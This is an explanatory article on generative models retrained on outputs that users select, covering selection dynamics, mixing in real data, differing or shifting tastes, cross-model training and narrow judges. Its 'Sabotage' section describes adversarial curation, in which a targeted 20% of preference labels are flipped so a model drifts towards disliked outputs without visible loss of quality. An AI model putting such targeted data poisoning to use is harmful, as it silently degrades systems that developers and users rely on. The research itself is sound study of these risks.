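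The claim that people label failures is weaker. JourneyDB omits the three pictures that a user passes over, so a model trained on it can't compare them with the one the user chose. The failures that people mock are probably the obvious ones. Quoting a false answer to criticise it also puts another copy online, and if others copy the answer without the criticism, it looks like ordinary text.

Gwern replies that a model can learn a consistent error as a style. A future model can learn to recognise DALL·E 2's malformed hands and draw them only on request, just as a painter who knows Dalí's melting watches can still paint a normal one. This is convincing for errors that are visible in the output, but less so for errors such as a false date, which looks just like a true one.

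Good work is also easier to recognise in pictures than in text. People can easily see when a hand in a picture has too many fingers, but the students in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues often accepted faulty programs even though they could test them. Users' choices are therefore more likely to preserve visible quality than factual accuracy.

Gwern also argues that old datasets remain available and that developers had used only a small part of the world's images. This argument doesn't depend on users, and the result for accumulated data supports it, provided that developers keep giving the older data enough weight.

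### What repeated selection leads to

Ferbach and colleagues work out what happens if users do select what they like. A user sees K outputs from the current model and picks output x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) measures how much people like it. For K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next model trains only on the picks, without seeing any scores or rejected outputs. If it reproduces the distribution of the picks exactly, then

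pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · Hₜ(x)

where Hₜ(x) is K times the chance that x wins against K − 1 random outputs of the current model. An output becomes more common if it wins more often than one time in K.

Suppose a model can give a good, a fair or a poor answer, with e^r equal to 4, 2 and 1. The good answer then beats the fair one two times out of three and the poor one four times out of five, and the fair answer beats the poor one two times out of three. The model starts with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and users choose between two answers at a time. Against a random opponent, the good answer wins with probability

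0.2 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.7

Doubling this gives H = 1.4, so its share rises from 20% to 28%. Applying the same rule to every answer, round after round, gives:

| Round | Good | Fair | Poor | Average of e^r | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 30% | 50% | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 28% | 33% | 39% | 2.17 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 2.47 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 48% | 33% | 19% | 2.78 | 1.49 |
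| 10 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 3.89 | 0.31 |

The fair answer's share rises at first, while it is still compared with many poor answers, and falls once the good answer is common. Variety, measured by entropy, doesn't fall immediately either. After three rounds it is back at its starting level, although the model is much better, and it falls steeply later.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

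(K − 1)/K · Var(e^r) / e^(r_max)

where r_max is the highest score among the starting model's outputs. In the first round of the example this guarantees a rise of 0.16, and the actual rise is 0.27. The average can't exceed e^(r_max), so the rises must eventually shrink to nothing, which is possible only if the variance does too. In the end, every output has the highest score.

This can leave more than one output. If the good answer stood for fifty equally popular poems, all fifty would survive in their original proportions. Under the theorem, selection removes only the variety that affects people's choices. In practice, though, some of the fifty would gradually disappear because samples are finite, and people's preference for familiar text would favour the most common ones.

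If K is very large, t rounds of selection have the same effect as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 1/t. Three rounds would then bring the good answer to 82%. A developer who runs RLHF chooses β, but if models keep training on what web users select, the effective penalty weakens with every generation without anyone choosing this.

### Adding real data

Now let a share g of each training set consist of selected outputs, and let the rest come from a fixed set of real data:

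pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − g) · p_real(x) + g · pₜ(x) · Hₜ(x)

If g is 50% in the example and the real data have the starting proportions, the shares settle at about 30%, 31% and 39%. The good answer is more common than in the real data, but the others don't disappear.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the model can't move far from the real data if g is below 1/K. Selection can make an output at most K times as common in one round, and the real data dilute this increase each time. The KL divergence from the real data therefore never exceeds

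log₂ [(1 − g) / (1 − gK)]

bits. With four candidates and 10% generated data, this is 0.58 bits. The guarantee ends at 25% generated data for four candidates, although the example shows that a model can remain stable outside the guaranteed range.

They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, using an image classifier to simulate the users' choices. When selection favoured images that looked like aeroplanes, the model ended up producing almost nothing else. When selection favoured any image that the classifier could label confidently, the model's output also became uneven across classes, because some classes are easier to classify. When two thirds of the training data was real, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average score still rose.

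A fixed amount of real data becomes a smaller share of the total as generated data accumulate. If every round adds as many generated examples as there were real ones, the real data make up half of the total after one round and 1% after 99. Qiao and colleagues prove that selection towards a single ideal can then remove all the variance, even though nobody discards any data. The variance falls as a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly.

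### Users with different tastes

The founding theorem assumes that all users share one fixed preference. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) consider two groups with different preferences, one of which makes a share q of the choices. They prove that both groups' favourite outputs can survive without any real data. If each group strongly prefers its own kind of output and chooses from many candidates, the model settles close to a mixture in which the first group's kind has a share q and the second's has 1 − q. They also show that this split is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for a fair compromise, although its fairness depends on who set q.

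Whether a minority preference survives can depend on how many candidates users choose from. Suppose 60% of users always choose a formal poem if they see one, and 40% always choose a funny one. With very many candidates, every user finds the kind they prefer, and 40% of the selected poems are funny. With two candidates, formal poems win 60% of all mixed pairs, just as they would if all users shared one noisy preference, and funny poems eventually disappear with repeated training.

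When funny poems have fallen to a small share ε, a user shown K candidates sees a funny one with a probability of about Kε. If a minority m of users always picks it, the next share is about mKε, so funny poems recover only if m is greater than 1/K. With four candidates, a 40% minority is enough to keep funny poems from disappearing, and their share settles at about 32%. A 10% minority would need more than ten candidates.

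The image experiments by Falahati and colleagues also show that a minority's preference can almost disappear. They again used CIFAR-10, with each simulated group preferring one class. The entropy of the classes was 0.05 bits with a single preference and 1.58 bits with two equally frequent ones. When one of two preferences made 30% of the choices, the entropy was again 0.05 bits, far below the 0.88 bits of a 30:70 mixture. Five equally frequent preferences gave 2.43 bits and also the best images. Having several preferences doesn't help when they are too similar, because the model then converges on a compromise between them.

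### Users who come to like what they see

Users' tastes can also change in response to the model. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, represent a user's preference and each output's features as lists of numbers. After every round, the preference moves a fraction d of the way towards the average features of the model's outputs. If one output starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and the users' preferences, it takes over. Which output takes over then depends on the starting point, so its success is not evidence that people would have preferred it without the model's influence. As tastes move towards the model's outputs, users' choices become easier to predict from those outputs and so add less outside information.

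In the main experiment, simulated users who started out preferring aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and users who preferred cats did the same for cats. This provides little evidence about changing tastes, because with d = 0.01, about 82% of the original preference remained after 20 rounds, and a fixed preference would have had much the same effect.

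When 90% of the training data were real, both groups of users ended up with nearly balanced classes. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough real data, training always reaches the same outcome, whatever the starting point, but their threshold for "enough" is extremely conservative. At the experiment's settings, it would allow fewer than one in ten billion training images to be generated.

The choice of real data matters as well as the amount. When half the training data was drawn evenly from the real images, four classes that the researchers wanted to protect fell to between 5.9% and 7.7% of the outputs. When only a third of the data was real images, but these were chosen to favour those classes, each class stayed above 8%.

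### Sabotage

Some users may select outputs that others dislike, for example to harm a competitor's model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) proves that the average of e^r still rises if the malicious users' scores correlate positively with the genuine ones. The increase is not guaranteed if the correlation is negative.

The model can still improve when some users' choices correlate negatively with quality. If 20% of users in the three-answer example chose in exactly the opposite way, the good answer's share would rise from 20% to 24.8% in the first round instead of 28%. These users would have to make half of all choices to stop the improvement.

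Targeted sabotage is more dangerous. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Wei and Zhang reversed the 20% of preference labels that would do the most damage, then used a reward model trained on the labels to select images for training. The model came to produce mostly the classes that users liked least. Reversing labels at random had much less consistent effects. The images didn't look noticeably worse, so checking their quality one by one might not have revealed the problem. Adding real data moved the classes back towards their proportions in that data but didn't restore what users preferred.

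### Models that train on each other's outputs

A model trained on web data may also train on outputs that users of other models have selected. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models that each train on real data, their own outputs and the other model's outputs. They prove that both models converge if each training set contains enough real data, but the proof relies on assumptions about the training loss that large neural networks generally don't meet. In this setting, more human selection can make a model worse by its own users' standards.

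One reason is that the two models' users may want different things. In an image experiment, one model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Raising the share of selected images in the first model's training data from 50% to 60% improved its score when at most 30% of its generated data came from the other model, but lowered its score when more than 30% did.

The feedback between models can also reverse an effect that is good in itself. Suppose extra selection directly raises a wanted feature by 1 unit and lowers another feature by 2, and that 0.6 of the final change in each feature carries over to the other through the second model. The wanted feature then changes by x and the other by y, where

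x = 1 + 0.6y and y = −2 + 0.6x

so x is about −0.31, and the wanted feature ends up lower than before. (Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, but with feedback so strong that repeated training would move ever further from the solution instead of reaching it.)

### Judges with a narrow view

A judge may also discard good outputs because they are unfamiliar. Qiao and colleagues consider a hospital that filters generated data by comparing them with data from its own few patients. The hospital can mistake a rare but real condition for an error if none of those patients has it. This resembles the convergence to the judge's own estimate that Yi and colleagues proved, but here the judge's standard is too narrow and may also be off-centre.

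Their main experiments divided real images unevenly among ten parties and used a party's images as the standard for filtering. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, two of three common filters gave worse images than random selection, with Fréchet Inception Distances of 115 and 116 against 106 (lower is better). The third gave better images, at 102. On photographs of faces, which resemble each other more, all three filters beat random selection. The filters also helped when each party had a representative sample.

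Combining information from all ten parties reduced the distance on CIFAR-10 to 85 with one method and 71 with another, without any party sharing its raw images. No people judged images in these experiments, but the same problem could arise if a few similar annotators filtered answers for the whole world.

### Experiments with language models

Most of this evidence comes from mathematical analysis and from experiments on small image models in which programs took the place of users. The results on sabotage and on the harm from additional selection have no comparable demonstration in language models.

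The best evidence from language models concerns mixed preferences. Falahati and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B for 30 rounds, each time fine-tuning it on a selection from 500 texts it had generated. A reward model scored helpfulness and a classifier scored safety. Selecting for only one of these made the model worse on the other. When each criterion was used for half of the choices, the model did reasonably well on both. Its texts were also more varied, with about 60% of two-word sequences being distinct, compared with 47–49% under a single criterion. Its ability to predict unseen text still deteriorated, though less than with one criterion.

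In a simpler test, they trained a small GPT-2 model with half of the choices favouring one text length and half favouring another. The model's texts stayed more varied in length when the two favoured lengths were further apart. Text length is easy to measure, but this result doesn't show whether a model keeps rare facts or unusual opinions.

Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a summariser of long articles and a paraphraser of short texts, entirely on each other's selected outputs. Each model's score barely changed on its own task but improved on the other model's kind of text. The summariser, for example, had trained only on short texts, so it got better at shortening those but not at summarising long articles. The benefit of training a language model on selected web text may therefore depend on whether people selected it for tasks like those the model will perform.
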